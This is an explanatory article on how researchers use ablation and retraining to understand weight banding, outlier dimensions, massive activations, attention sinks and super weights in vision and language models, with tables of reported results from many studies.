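Researchers found a cause for one pattern in vision networks by mapping where it appeared across models. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes the pattern, which occurs in the last convolutional layer of image classifiers. A convolutional layer applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in an image. In the last such layer, the filters form uniform horizontal stripes, which look so unlike the rest of the network that the researchers first took them for a bug. The stripes mean that the filters respond to relative vertical position and largely ignore horizontal position.

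Petrov and colleagues found the bands in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet. These networks differ in many ways, so one absence among four cannot identify a cause, but it suggested a candidate. The networks with bands have a pooling step between the last convolutions and the final layers. Global average pooling averages each feature over the whole image, which discards its position. AlexNet has no such step, and the weights applied to the output of its last convolutional layer vary strongly with vertical position. If height in the image helps in recognising objects, the other networks might have to record it before pooling removes it, and the bands could be how they do so.

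The researchers tested this on a simplified network that reliably produced bands. Rotating all the training images by 90 degrees turned the bands vertical, which ruled out a numerical bug and showed that the bands come from the images. Removing global average pooling made the bands disappear, but that version had 49 times as many weights in its final layer and overfitted, so pooling was not the only thing that changed. A third version averaged only along each row, which preserves vertical position. The bands vanished from its last layer but, to the researchers' surprise, appeared clearly in the layer before it.

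Petrov and colleagues then retrained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch. Rotating the training images rotated the bands in all three networks. Removing the pooling step before the final layers eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19. That step is therefore a cause of banding in some networks, but it isn't necessary in all of them. VGG19 also has earlier pooling steps, which might be enough to produce the bands. The obvious next experiment is to remove those one at a time.

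## Removing a pattern to see what it does: outlier dimensions and massive activations

Knowing where a pattern appears does not show whether the network uses it, so researchers usually test this by ablation. They change one component of a trained model, run the model as before and measure how much worse its predictions become. This requires no retraining, so it works even on models that few people could afford to retrain. But the results are easy to misread. Researchers knew that removing a few enormous numbers could ruin a language model's predictions, but it took about three more years to get good evidence of what those numbers do.

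### What to put in place of a value

The next layer requires a number in every position, so researchers ablate an activation by replacing it with another value. They mostly use zero, the activation's average over many inputs, or its value on another input.

The effect of removing a value can depend heavily on what replaces it. Suppose a coordinate h equals 1000 on every input, and the next layer computes h − 1000 + x, where x carries all the information. Setting h to zero throws the output off by 1000 and ruins everything downstream. Replacing h with its average, or with its value from another input, changes nothing. The network depends on h, but h does nothing useful, since deleting both h and the −1000 would leave a simpler network with the same outputs. So if zeroing a value does a lot of damage, the rest of the network must rely on the value being there, but the damage does not show what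 the value is for.

Now suppose h is 900 on French text and 1100 on English text, and a later layer uses it to tell the languages apart. Swapping in values from random inputs often gives the wrong language and makes predictions worse, which shows that h carries information. Replacing h with its average, 1000, also makes predictions worse, but some of the damage could come from using a value that never occurs in normal use. Swapping is therefore the safer test for an activation whose values form clusters.

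A random control measures how much harm comes from removing arbitrary components. The researcher ablates the same number of other components, picked at random, and repeats this many times. Ideally the control also matches the size of the change, because setting a value of 2,600 to zero moves the vector 13,000 times as far as setting a value of 0.2 to zero. A control that matches only the number of components can show that removing the original ones does more harm than removing others, but a different change of the same size might do just as much harm.

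### Two dimensions of BERT

Many studies had found that BERT still works well after researchers delete large parts of it. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found an exception. They examined the LayerNorm at the end of each layer, looking for coordinates whose learned scale and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Two of the standard BERT's 768 coordinates qualified, numbers 308 and 381.

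Setting a coordinate's scale and offset to zero in all 12 layers makes it zero at the end of every layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues did this to two outlier coordinates in BERT, they changed 48 numbers, less than 0.0001 per cent of the model's weights, and its loss at filling in missing words rose from 2.30 to 4.53 (a perplexity of about 93 instead of 10). When they disabled random pairs of other coordinates, the loss averaged 2.31 over 1,000 runs.

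To control for size, they also disabled the 24 largest scales anywhere in the model, together with their offsets, which gave a loss of 2.74. Doing the same for the 24 largest offsets gave 3.42. Large parameters therefore matter more than random ones, but disabling parameters that all belonged to the same two coordinates did the most damage.

Next they fine-tuned BERT on several language tasks and disabled the outliers afterwards. The score fell by 44 points on a test of sentence similarity and by 32 on a test of grammar. Disabling coordinate 308 alone lowered the similarity score by 23 points and the grammar score by only 2, while disabling coordinate 381 alone lowered them by 4 and 22. But when they disabled both coordinates before fine-tuning, BERT ended up at most 3 points worse on any task. Fine-tuning can evidently make up for the loss of the outliers. Kovaleva and colleagues point out,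 however, that even a BERT with random weights can learn these tasks fairly well through fine-tuning, which weakens this evidence.

Two published copies of the same BERT design had their outliers at different coordinates. GPT-2 Large also has outliers. Disabling the most important one raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six raised its perplexity more than 300-fold. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Large was less sensitive because it is bigger. Their method may also have weakened the effect. Because GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, they disabled the weights that the feed-forward blocks use to write to the coordinate, and the attention blocks could still write to it.

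### Outliers and 8-bit compression

A year later the outliers became a practical problem. Models usually store each number in 16 or 32 bits. Storing it in 8 bits saves memory but allows only whole numbers from −127 to 127. The simplest method divides a set of values by the largest of them, multiplies by 127 and rounds the results. If the largest value is 3, each step between whole numbers represents about 0.02. If one value is 60, each step represents about 0.47, and every value between −0.23 and 0.23 becomes zero. One outlier can therefore erase much of the information in the other coordinates.

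Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that the simple method raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, making it worse than a compressed model half its size. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value was at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6 per cent of the tokens. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 such values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates.

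Dettmers and colleagues found that these outliers seemed to spread suddenly when plotted against model size, but smoothly when plotted against perplexity. Between models of 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65 to 100 per cent, and the share of token positions from 35 to 75 per cent. This comparison mixes training recipes, since the 6-billion-parameter model appears to be EleutherAI's GPT-J while the 6.7-billion one came from Meta. A magnitude cut-off of 6 can also turn steady growth into a jump, just as exact-match scoring can. But the cut-off does not explain everything, because the median size of the outliers climbed steeply too once they were present in every layer.

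Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier coordinates to zero, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 per cent. Removing seven random coordinates raised it by only 0.1 per cent. In attention, each token's weights over the tokens available to it sum to one. Removing the outliers cut the largest of these weights from about 40 per cent to about 20 per cent on average, so the outliers evidently help attention concentrate on particular tokens.

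LLM.int8() works around the outliers without requiring anyone to know what they are for. It multiplies the few outlier coordinates in 16 bits and the other 99.9 per cent in 8 bits, with a separate scale for each row and column. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this brought perplexity back to 12.45. Using separate scales without 16-bit multiplication for the outliers only brought it down to 16.48. The method reduced the memory needed for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, by a factor of 1.96, so it could run on a single server with eight consumer graphics cards.

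### The first token as an attention sink

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found a related dependence when they tried to run chatbots on very long texts. To produce each new token, a transformer compares the current token's query vector with each earlier token's key vector. The results become attention weights, which are all positive and add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the earlier tokens' value vectors. The model keeps the keys and values in memory, so memory use grows with the text. An obvious remedy is to keep only the most recent keys and values.

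That fails as soon as the first token drops out. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity on a book was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. To find out whether the opening words mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity was still only 5.60. The model therefore needs some tokens from the start of the text, but their content hardly matters.

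In most layers, much of the attention goes to the first token. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. They argue that the weights have to add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, so the model learns to put the surplus somewhere harmless, and that the first token serves this purpose because every later token can attend to it. If the sink receives 90 per cent of the weight and is then removed, every other token's weight grows tenfold. As with the −1000 in the toy example, the damage could come entirely from upsetting a balance rather than from losing content.

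Models differ in how much they depend on the initial tokens. Restoring four of them reduced perplexity from 3,360 to 9.6 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 17.9 to 12.1 in Falcon-7B.

StreamingLLM, the resulting method, permanently keeps the first four tokens alongside a moving window of recent ones. It numbers positions within this stored set rather than within the whole text, so position numbers never exceed those used in training. Several families of models remained stable over 4 million tokens, and the method ran up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window for each new token. It does not give a model a longer memory, because it discards everything between the first four tokens and the recent window.

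### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) linked the sinks to extreme values in the residual stream. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, each layer outputs roughly 40,000 numbers. Their median size is about 0.2, but up to four of them are in the hundreds or thousands, and the largest is around 2,600. In this model, the extreme values always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear in layer 2 and hardly change until layer 30. While they are present, most attention goes to the tokens that have them.

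Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if it is larger than 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. They distinguish massive activations, which occur at very few tokens, from the outlier dimensions of Dettmers and colleagues, which are large at many tokens. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these contained massive activations. This is partly a matter of definition, because an outlier dimension must be large at 6 per cent of tokens or more, which rules out a coordinate that is large at only two tokens in 4,096.

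They then replaced the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and ran the rest of the model as normal. They measured perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles and averaged accuracy over five sets of questions.

| Replacement | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
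| Zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40 per cent on these questions, so zeroing at most four numbers left the models with no measurable ability. Replacing them with their averages over 100 other texts did no harm. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations was also harmless, but this control matches the number of activations changed, not the size of the change. No other activations in the model are nearly as large, so none can serve as a size-matched control. Replacing the large activations with their averages is more informative, because it keeps them large and removes only their variation.

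### Bias, scratch space or computation

Conjecture guessed that GPT-2's outliers might serve as scratch space for garbage values, act as a large bias (a constant that the model adds regardless of the input), play some role in normalisation, or take part in the model's real computation.

Sun and colleagues found that setting the values to zero does harm but setting them to their average does not, as expected if the model needs a constant. Neither replacement should do much harm if the values had no function, and both should if their exact size carried information about the text. The values also vary little. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest in magnitude averages about −1,278, with a standard deviation of only 15.

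Sun and colleagues inserted the averages at the same tokens where the massive activations were, so the experiment did not test whether the locations matter. In LLaMA2-7B, the location of the first full stop depends on the text, and a later layer could use that information. Testing this would require moving the massive activation to a different token.

The stored value is constant, so "bias" describes it well, but the model may still use it differently for different inputs. A token that gives 95 per cent of its attention to the sink takes little from the rest of the text, while one that gives it 20 per cent takes much more. Each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) could use the sink to switch itself off, depending on the current token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* argues for this based on models trained from scratch.

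### What normalisation does to the token

The guess about normalisation is harder to separate from the guess about bias, because a large constant both acts as a bias and affects normalisation. Take a vector with 4,096 entries, one equal to 1000 and the rest equal to 1. The squares add up to 1,004,095, so the root mean square is about 15.7. After RMSNorm divides by this, the large entry is about 64 and each of the others is about 0.06. These small entries carry the token's own content, and together they make up only 0.4 per cent of the squared length.

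Making the spike larger would change little. No entry can exceed the square root of 4,096, which is 64, so a spike of 2000 would also come out at about 64, while the other entries would fall to 0.03.

Normalisation also makes different tokens look alike. If two tokens have unrelated content, with a cosine similarity of zero, and each gets the same spike of 1000, their similarity rises to about 0.996. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* measured similarities close to 1 for such tokens in Llama 2 7B. It also tested every word in the vocabulary of Llama 2 13B and found that 31,889 out of 32,000 produce massive activations when they come first. Later layers therefore receive almost the same vector whatever the first word is, which explains why Xiao and colleagues could replace the opening words with line breaks.

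The keys and values computed from that vector are therefore almost the same too. Sun and colleagues split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The first part was nearly identical at every later token and very similar across different texts, as a bias should be.

Zeroing the spike in the 4,096-entry vector therefore removes one coordinate and also makes the other 4,095 about 16 times larger when they reach the next layer. The word's suppressed content reappears, the token's key changes, and attention that used to go to the sink has to go elsewhere. Any of these changes could cause the collapse. A cleaner experiment would zero the spike but still divide by the old root mean square, which would remove the constant without amplifying the word's content.

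For ordinary outlier dimensions, the side effect is much smaller. If six entries out of 4,096 are 20 times as large as the rest, zeroing them enlarges the others by only about 26 per cent. That makes it more likely that the damage in the experiments of Dettmers and colleagues came from losing the outliers themselves, although a 26 per cent change in nearly every coordinate of every layer is not small. In the 2026 conference talk *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu argues that the main function of outliers is to work with normalisation to rescale everything else, both in the residual stream and in attention, where a sink's large score shrinks the weights of the other tokens.

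### Models that survive zeroing

The collapse in LLaMA2 turned out not to be universal. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the two replacements on many more models, with the usual marker at the start of each text. They took averages separately for first tokens and later ones. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia articles:

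| Model | Unchanged | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |

Replacing massive activations with their average was harmless in almost every case, so the claim that their exact values carry no needed information holds up well. There is less support for the claim that models cannot do without them. For GPT-2, the model that prompted Conjecture's question, this experiment does not even rule out that they are garbage.

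Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They noticed a weak tendency for zeroing to do more harm in models whose massive activations rise steeply in the first layers, stay level and fall steeply at the end. This may be because they zeroed the values in only one layer. If a single early layer writes the spike, zeroing it once removes it from all later layers. In Falcon-2-11B the spike grows in several steps through the middle of the network, so later layers may rebuild it. Zeroing the coordinate after every layer would test this explanation.

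The GPT-2 result does not necessarily contradict Conjecture's report that zeroing the outliers made predictions much worse, because the two experiments removed different values. Conjecture's outliers were large at many tokens, while Owen and colleagues removed only values that met the definition of a massive activation, which in GPT-2 occur at the first token. There is good evidence that massive activations act as constants in LLaMA and similar models, but it does not automatically extend to the GPT-2 outliers that Conjecture described. Setting each of those outlier coordinates to its average at every token would test whether they also act as constants.

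Massive activations can also depend on the input. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had them only when the text began with the start marker. Someone whose software leaves out the marker would conclude that these models have none.

Weakening the spikes is also different from removing them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that such a rigid vector makes attention less responsive to the input. They masked some of the coordinates that normalisation amplifies most, after the layer where the spikes appear and before the input to attention. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised scores on five sets of questions by 0.1 to 0.9 points without further training. The gains are small, but zeroing the spikes in other models causes a collapse. A component may therefore not be at its best setting, even if removing it badly damages the model.

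### Single weights

Ablation can also target the weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that deleting one of a model's billions of weights can destroy its ability to produce text. Perplexity rose by three orders of magnitude, and accuracy on test questions fell to the level of guessing. Llama-7B, for example, produced gibberish.

The collapse after deleting this weight doesn't show that the weight contains the model's knowledge of language. Super weights occur together with massive activations, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found unusually large entries in the feed-forward matrices that write the spikes in Llama 2 7B. If the super weight mainly produces a massive activation, deleting it is another way to set that activation to zero, and the collapse is ambiguous in the same way.

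*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes experiments that updated only 100 to 8,192 of the largest super weights and froze everything else. This training failed, so a weight can be indispensable to a finished model without being a good place to store new information.

Removing larger components can have a similar effect. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of these experts sharply reduces output quality, especially in mathematical reasoning. The same caution applies, because scores on reasoning tests may be the first to fall when anything basic goes wrong.

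Whatever super weights are for, a compression method that treats all weights alike can lose the one that matters most. One common method keeps only a matrix's largest singular values and the directions that go with them. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) found that restoring a single super weight this way took at least 1,500 singular values, far more than engineers keep in practice. The result was much the same in a layer without a super weight, so individual entries are hard to recover in general. But storing the super weight separately takes almost no extra memory, and the reasoning is the same as for keeping six outlier coordinates in 16 bits.

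Very large values can also break a model that hasn't been compressed. The common 16-bit format cannot represent numbers above about 65,500. Owen and colleagues describe how some activations in Gemma 3 exceeded this limit and became infinite, which spoiled both ordinary use and fine-tuning.

### Registers in vision models

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in CLIP and DINOv2, but not in MAE, the third large vision model they examined. The activations appeared at varying patches, perhaps because an image has no first word that every other token can attend to. In CLIP, zeroing the two largest activations significantly reduced accuracy at recognising objects, while replacing them with their average values made almost no difference.

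Some patches in these models attract a lot of attention for no visible reason, which makes attention maps hard to read. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. Models trained with registers had smoother attention maps and did better on downstream tasks. Darcet and colleagues suggested that the registers gather information about the image as a whole.

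Sun and colleagues tested this suggestion by replacing every register, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, so that the registers held no information about the particular image. If the model had been using them to summarise the image, accuracy should have fallen. It hardly changed in any of four model sizes, going from 81.9 to 81.7 per cent in the smallest and staying at 87.0 per cent in the largest. In the largest model, the massive activations had moved from the image patches to one of the four registers, which also received most of the attention from the classification token.

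For object recognition, then, the registers seem mainly to hold constants, so the image patches don't have to. They might still carry information that matters for other tasks, such as outlining each object in a scene. A test of object recognition could miss this, since a model can often name the main object in a photograph without a detailed summary of the rest.

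## Retraining to find the cause of outliers and attention sinks

Ablation shows what a trained model depends on, but not why training produced that dependence. The other weights in LLaMA2-7B adapted to its massive activations during training, so zeroing those activations afterwards ruins the model's performance, even if training could have produced an equally good model without them. To test a suspected cause, researchers have to retrain from scratch with one choice changed and see whether the pattern still appears.

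### The cost of training again

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 6 billion parameters in about 72 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. A model with 52 billion parameters took about 20 days on 2,048 cores, roughly a hundred times as much computing. They therefore compared settings on small models and trained the large ones only with the best settings.

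They wanted to know which settings make a model degrade when its numbers are compressed to 8 bits. They first tried models with 410 million parameters, but these degraded so little that they couldn't be used to compare the settings. At 6 billion parameters, differences appeared early enough in training that partly trained models were enough to rank the settings.

A small model can substitute for a large one only if it develops the pattern being studied, and the training run must be long enough for that to happen. Kovaleva and colleagues retrained a medium-sized BERT and found that its outlier weights began to stand out only after about 50,000 steps. Their model had one outlier dimension, while the published version had two. So if two single runs with different settings differ by only one outlier dimension, that is weak evidence that the setting matters.

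### Adam and the coordinate axes

Conjecture suspected that an interaction between Adam and LayerNorm caused GPT-2's outliers. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why an outlier would appear on a single coordinate, and tested both Adam and LayerNorm as possible causes.

Every block reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If we rotate the stream and all these matrices to match, the network computes the same function with different coordinates (apart from a small dependence on coordinates in LayerNorm). Nothing in the architecture makes any particular coordinate special, so we should expect a large feature to point in an arbitrary direction. In a stream of 1,280 numbers, a feature of length 1 in a random direction contributes about 1/√1280, or 0.03, to a typical coordinate. If one coordinate is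 20 times as large as any other, something must favor the coordinate axes over other directions.

Elhage and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with heavier tails. The entries of a vector pointing in a random direction should have a kurtosis of about 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far higher, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with values above 6. When they applied a random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3.

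They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause by training a model with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector and so treats all directions alike. The model performed as well as before, and the tails of its activations were, if anything, heavier.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model's weights, its loss changed much less than it does between random seeds.

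They then trained two models with rotations built in. In one, every block read from and wrote to the residual stream through the same random rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks used for their own computation. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation, and the heavy tails nearly vanished everywhere. Both models performed as well as the original, so transformers can train well without outliers on the axes. The second result also suggests that outliers build up because all the layers share one set of coordinates.

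That left the Adam optimiser, which Elhage and colleagues considered the strongest remaining candidate. Plain gradient descent moves the weights directly against the gradient, whichever coordinates we use. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. If the gradient is (10, 1), Adam's first step is about equally long in both coordinates, which puts it 39 degrees away from the step plain gradient descent would take. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient lies along the first axis, the two steps point in the same direction. Adam therefore treats the axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues did not train with another optimiser to check whether Adam was the cause.

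In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models with several optimisers. They found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, both of which adjust each weight's step separately, and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent, which does not. This comparison alone is inconclusive because the model trained with stochastic gradient descent also had the worst perplexity, and outliers may appear only in models that have learned enough.

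Their new optimiser, OrthoAdam, removes that objection. It rotates the gradients before Adam computes its averages, so Adam's adjustments no longer line up with the model's own coordinates. Models trained with OrthoAdam performed as well as those trained with Adam and had no outliers. This is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers to appear in particular coordinates.

This result is weaker evidence about why the stream contains anything so large. A kurtosis of 3 means only that no single coordinate stands out, so it would not reveal a very large feature whose direction is spread across many coordinates. For example, the shared-rotation model of Elhage and colleagues had ordinary kurtosis in the stream but heavy tails after a rotation.

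### Weight decay and number format

Dettmers and colleagues found outliers in every layer once models reached 6.7 billion parameters, which suggested that size caused them. Ahmadian and colleagues doubted this because Meta's OPT-175B loses a lot of accuracy under simple 8-bit compression, while BLOOM-176B, which is nearly the same size, loses little. The two models differ in architecture, data and training, so comparing them could not identify the cause.

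Ahmadian and colleagues kept the architecture fixed at 6 billion parameters and varied the training settings. Compression reduced scores by 0.09 per cent when weight decay was 0.1, compared with 1.36 per cent when it was 0.001. Dropout made this reduction larger, and gradient clipping made it smaller. The 16-bit number format used in training mattered too. The bf16 format uses 8 bits for the exponent and fp16 uses 5, so bf16 covers a much wider range and is less likely to round tiny numbers to zero. Compression harmed models trained in fp16 more, reducing scores by 1.73 per cent when weight decay was 0.01. This fits the difference between BLOOM, which was trained in bf16, and OPT, which was trained in fp16 and loses more when compressed.

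Finally, they trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best settings. Compression to 8 bits barely affected its performance, while OPT-66B lost about 42 per cent on three of the same tasks. This result shows that large models are not inevitably fragile under compression.

The experiment provides less evidence about outliers themselves. No coordinate in any variant met Dettmers and colleagues' definition of an outlier, and looser definitions did not clearly track the damage from compression. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) similarly reports that, across optimisers, kurtosis and the ratio of the largest to the median activation did not predict accuracy after compression. Weight decay and number format changed the loss by less than two percentage points, so they may explain only a small part of OPT's collapse.

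More direct evidence supports the same conclusion about weight decay. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) found that applying weight decay to LayerNorm's scales strongly reduced the size of outliers in a small OPT model. *μnit Scaling* (2025), which changes how training scales the weights, produced models of 1 to 13 billion parameters with no outliers in the inputs to their blocks, but the paper does not identify which part of the recipe was responsible.

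### Softmax and the need to attend somewhere

Softmax takes the exponential of each of an attention head's scores and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the attention weights add up to one. If there are three tokens, all irrelevant, and each has a score of −5, each still gets a weight of a third.

Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the sum in the denominator of softmax, a change they call softmax-1. In the same example, each token now gets less than 1 per cent of the attention, which lets the head do almost nothing. They trained two GPT-2 models that differed only in this change. The first token received 46 per cent of all attention with ordinary softmax and 4 per cent with softmax-1, and the models performed equally well. But the outlier dimensions remained, so they concluded that outliers and attention sinks need separate explanations.

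They also tested Xiao and colleagues' suggestion that the sink is the first token because every later token can attend to it. When they let the first ten tokens all attend to one another, a sink still formed, but at the fifth token.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) replaced the exponential with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. Models trained this way had no sinks and a comparable loss. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum brought the sinks back. The sinks are therefore caused by requiring the weights to sum to one, not by the exponential. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this for a toy task in which the model must respond only at a trigger token. Any softmax model that does the task well must put nearly all its attention on a sink at every other token,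 but a model with ReLU attention can do the task without a sink.

Models with 1 billion parameters and sigmoid attention had no massive activations either, whereas Kaul and colleagues' outliers persisted with softmax-1. The two results may be compatible, because outlier dimensions and massive activations are different patterns. Perhaps the massive activations at the first token largely support the sink, while the outlier dimensions come from Adam.

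According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), two open models, MiMo-V2-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, already add a learned number for each head to the softmax denominator, instead of the 1 that softmax-1 adds.

### One change at a time at 7 billion parameters

Most of these experiments used small models, and each tested one possible cause. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani, LeCun and Zhu of New York University trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model many times, changing one group of settings at a time. They give the amount of training data as 100 billion tokens, but their appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is only 10 billion.

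They recorded each model's perplexity, its largest activation and its sink ratio. To compute the sink ratio, they ran texts of 64 tokens through the model and counted the share of attention heads in which some token in the first half received more than 30 per cent of the attention on average. These are some of the results:

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
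|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training data | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with only queries and keys normalised on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention heads of size 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
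| Loss counted only from position 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

In the pre-norm baseline, a block can add a vector of any size to the residual stream. Normalising the block's output as well limits how much it can add, and this reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Restricting the input normalisation to queries and keys reduced it to 92, which is too small to count as a massive activation under Sun, Chen and colleagues' definition. But 42 per cent of heads still had a sink. Perplexity was slightly better than the baseline's.

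An attention sink therefore does not need a massive activation. DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately and never divides by the vector's length, gave the same result with even more sinks. Each entry in the table seems to come from a single run, so the small drop from 46 to 42 per cent may be due to chance, but the 40-fold drop in the largest activation is very unlikely to be. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also found strong sinks in a model whose residual stream had no large outliers.

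The last row of the table seems to show the reverse, massive activations with almost no sinks. The NYU researchers trained this model to predict only tokens late in long texts, and they argue that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. But they measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, and the model was never trained to predict tokens at such early positions. It might have sinks in the long texts it was trained for. The evidence for massive activations without sinks is therefore weaker than the evidence for sinks without massive activations.

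Training can produce sinks without spikes when the architecture makes spikes difficult, but neither result rules out that spikes cause sinks in a standard pre-norm model.

Elhage and colleagues showed that LayerNorm's preference for certain coordinates does not cause outliers. In the NYU experiments, the important factors were the position of the normalisation and whether it divides by the length of the whole vector. Head size also matters. With 512 heads of size 8, which keeps the total width the same as 32 heads of size 128, only 11 per cent of heads had sinks. The researchers think a small head has too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the others.

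### How a spike forms

The NYU researchers also traced how trained models produce massive activations and turn them into attention sinks. They describe this process in Llama 2 7B in five steps.

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention blocks apply the same fixed matrix to it in every text. This pushes its vector towards a particular direction, s, almost regardless of the word. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar effect.
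2. The feed-forward block in the second layer strongly amplifies vectors near s and writes huge values to a few coordinates.
3. The middle layers add very little to those coordinates, so the residual stream carries the values along almost unchanged.
4. Normalisation then gives the spiked token nearly the same key in every text. In heads whose queries tend to lie close to this key, the token becomes a sink.
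5. A block near the end writes the same values with the opposite sign, which cancels the spike.

The amplification in the second step comes from the form of the feed-forward block. For a normalised input h, the block computes

W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) × (W_up h)),

where the multiplication is entry by entry and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). SiLU is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. If SiLU left its input unchanged, each output coordinate would be a sum of products of two entries of h. For the spike coordinates, one direction dominates this sum, and the output is roughly λ(s · h)², where λ is a large constant.

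In a model of width 4,096, a normalised vector has length 64. An unrelated token typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with s, so (s · h)² is about 1. A token with a similarity of 0.5 gives (64 × 0.5)², or 1,024. The squaring explains why a few tokens get values a thousand times larger than the rest. The spike coordinates all share the direction s, so they rise together in fixed proportions.

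Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, object that SiLU usually changes its input. They compared first-token vectors before and after SiLU in six models. If SiLU left its input nearly unchanged, both the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would be close to 1. They were 0.97 and 0.81 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B. Mao and colleagues judge that only LLaMA-2-7B roughly passes, although a DeepSeek model comes fairly close, with 0.92 and 0.77.

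They propose a simpler trigger, a single coordinate of the block's input (coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B). In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 at this coordinate and values below 2 in magnitude at all others. To test the proposal, they took random vectors, moved each vector's largest entry to coordinate 894, and fed them to the block. The output had massive activations. It had none when they moved the largest entry to coordinate 0 or 1742 instead.

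In their explanation, too, the block's output grows with the square of its input. Suppose the trigger coordinate has a large value x. Each hidden unit of the block receives about gx through W_gate and ux through W_up, where g and u are its weights for that coordinate. If g is positive, SiLU passes gx almost unchanged, so the unit's value is about gux². If g is negative, SiLU reduces gx to nearly zero. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one of the 8,192 hidden units accounts for nearly all of the result, and its column in W_down already has the shape of a massive activation.

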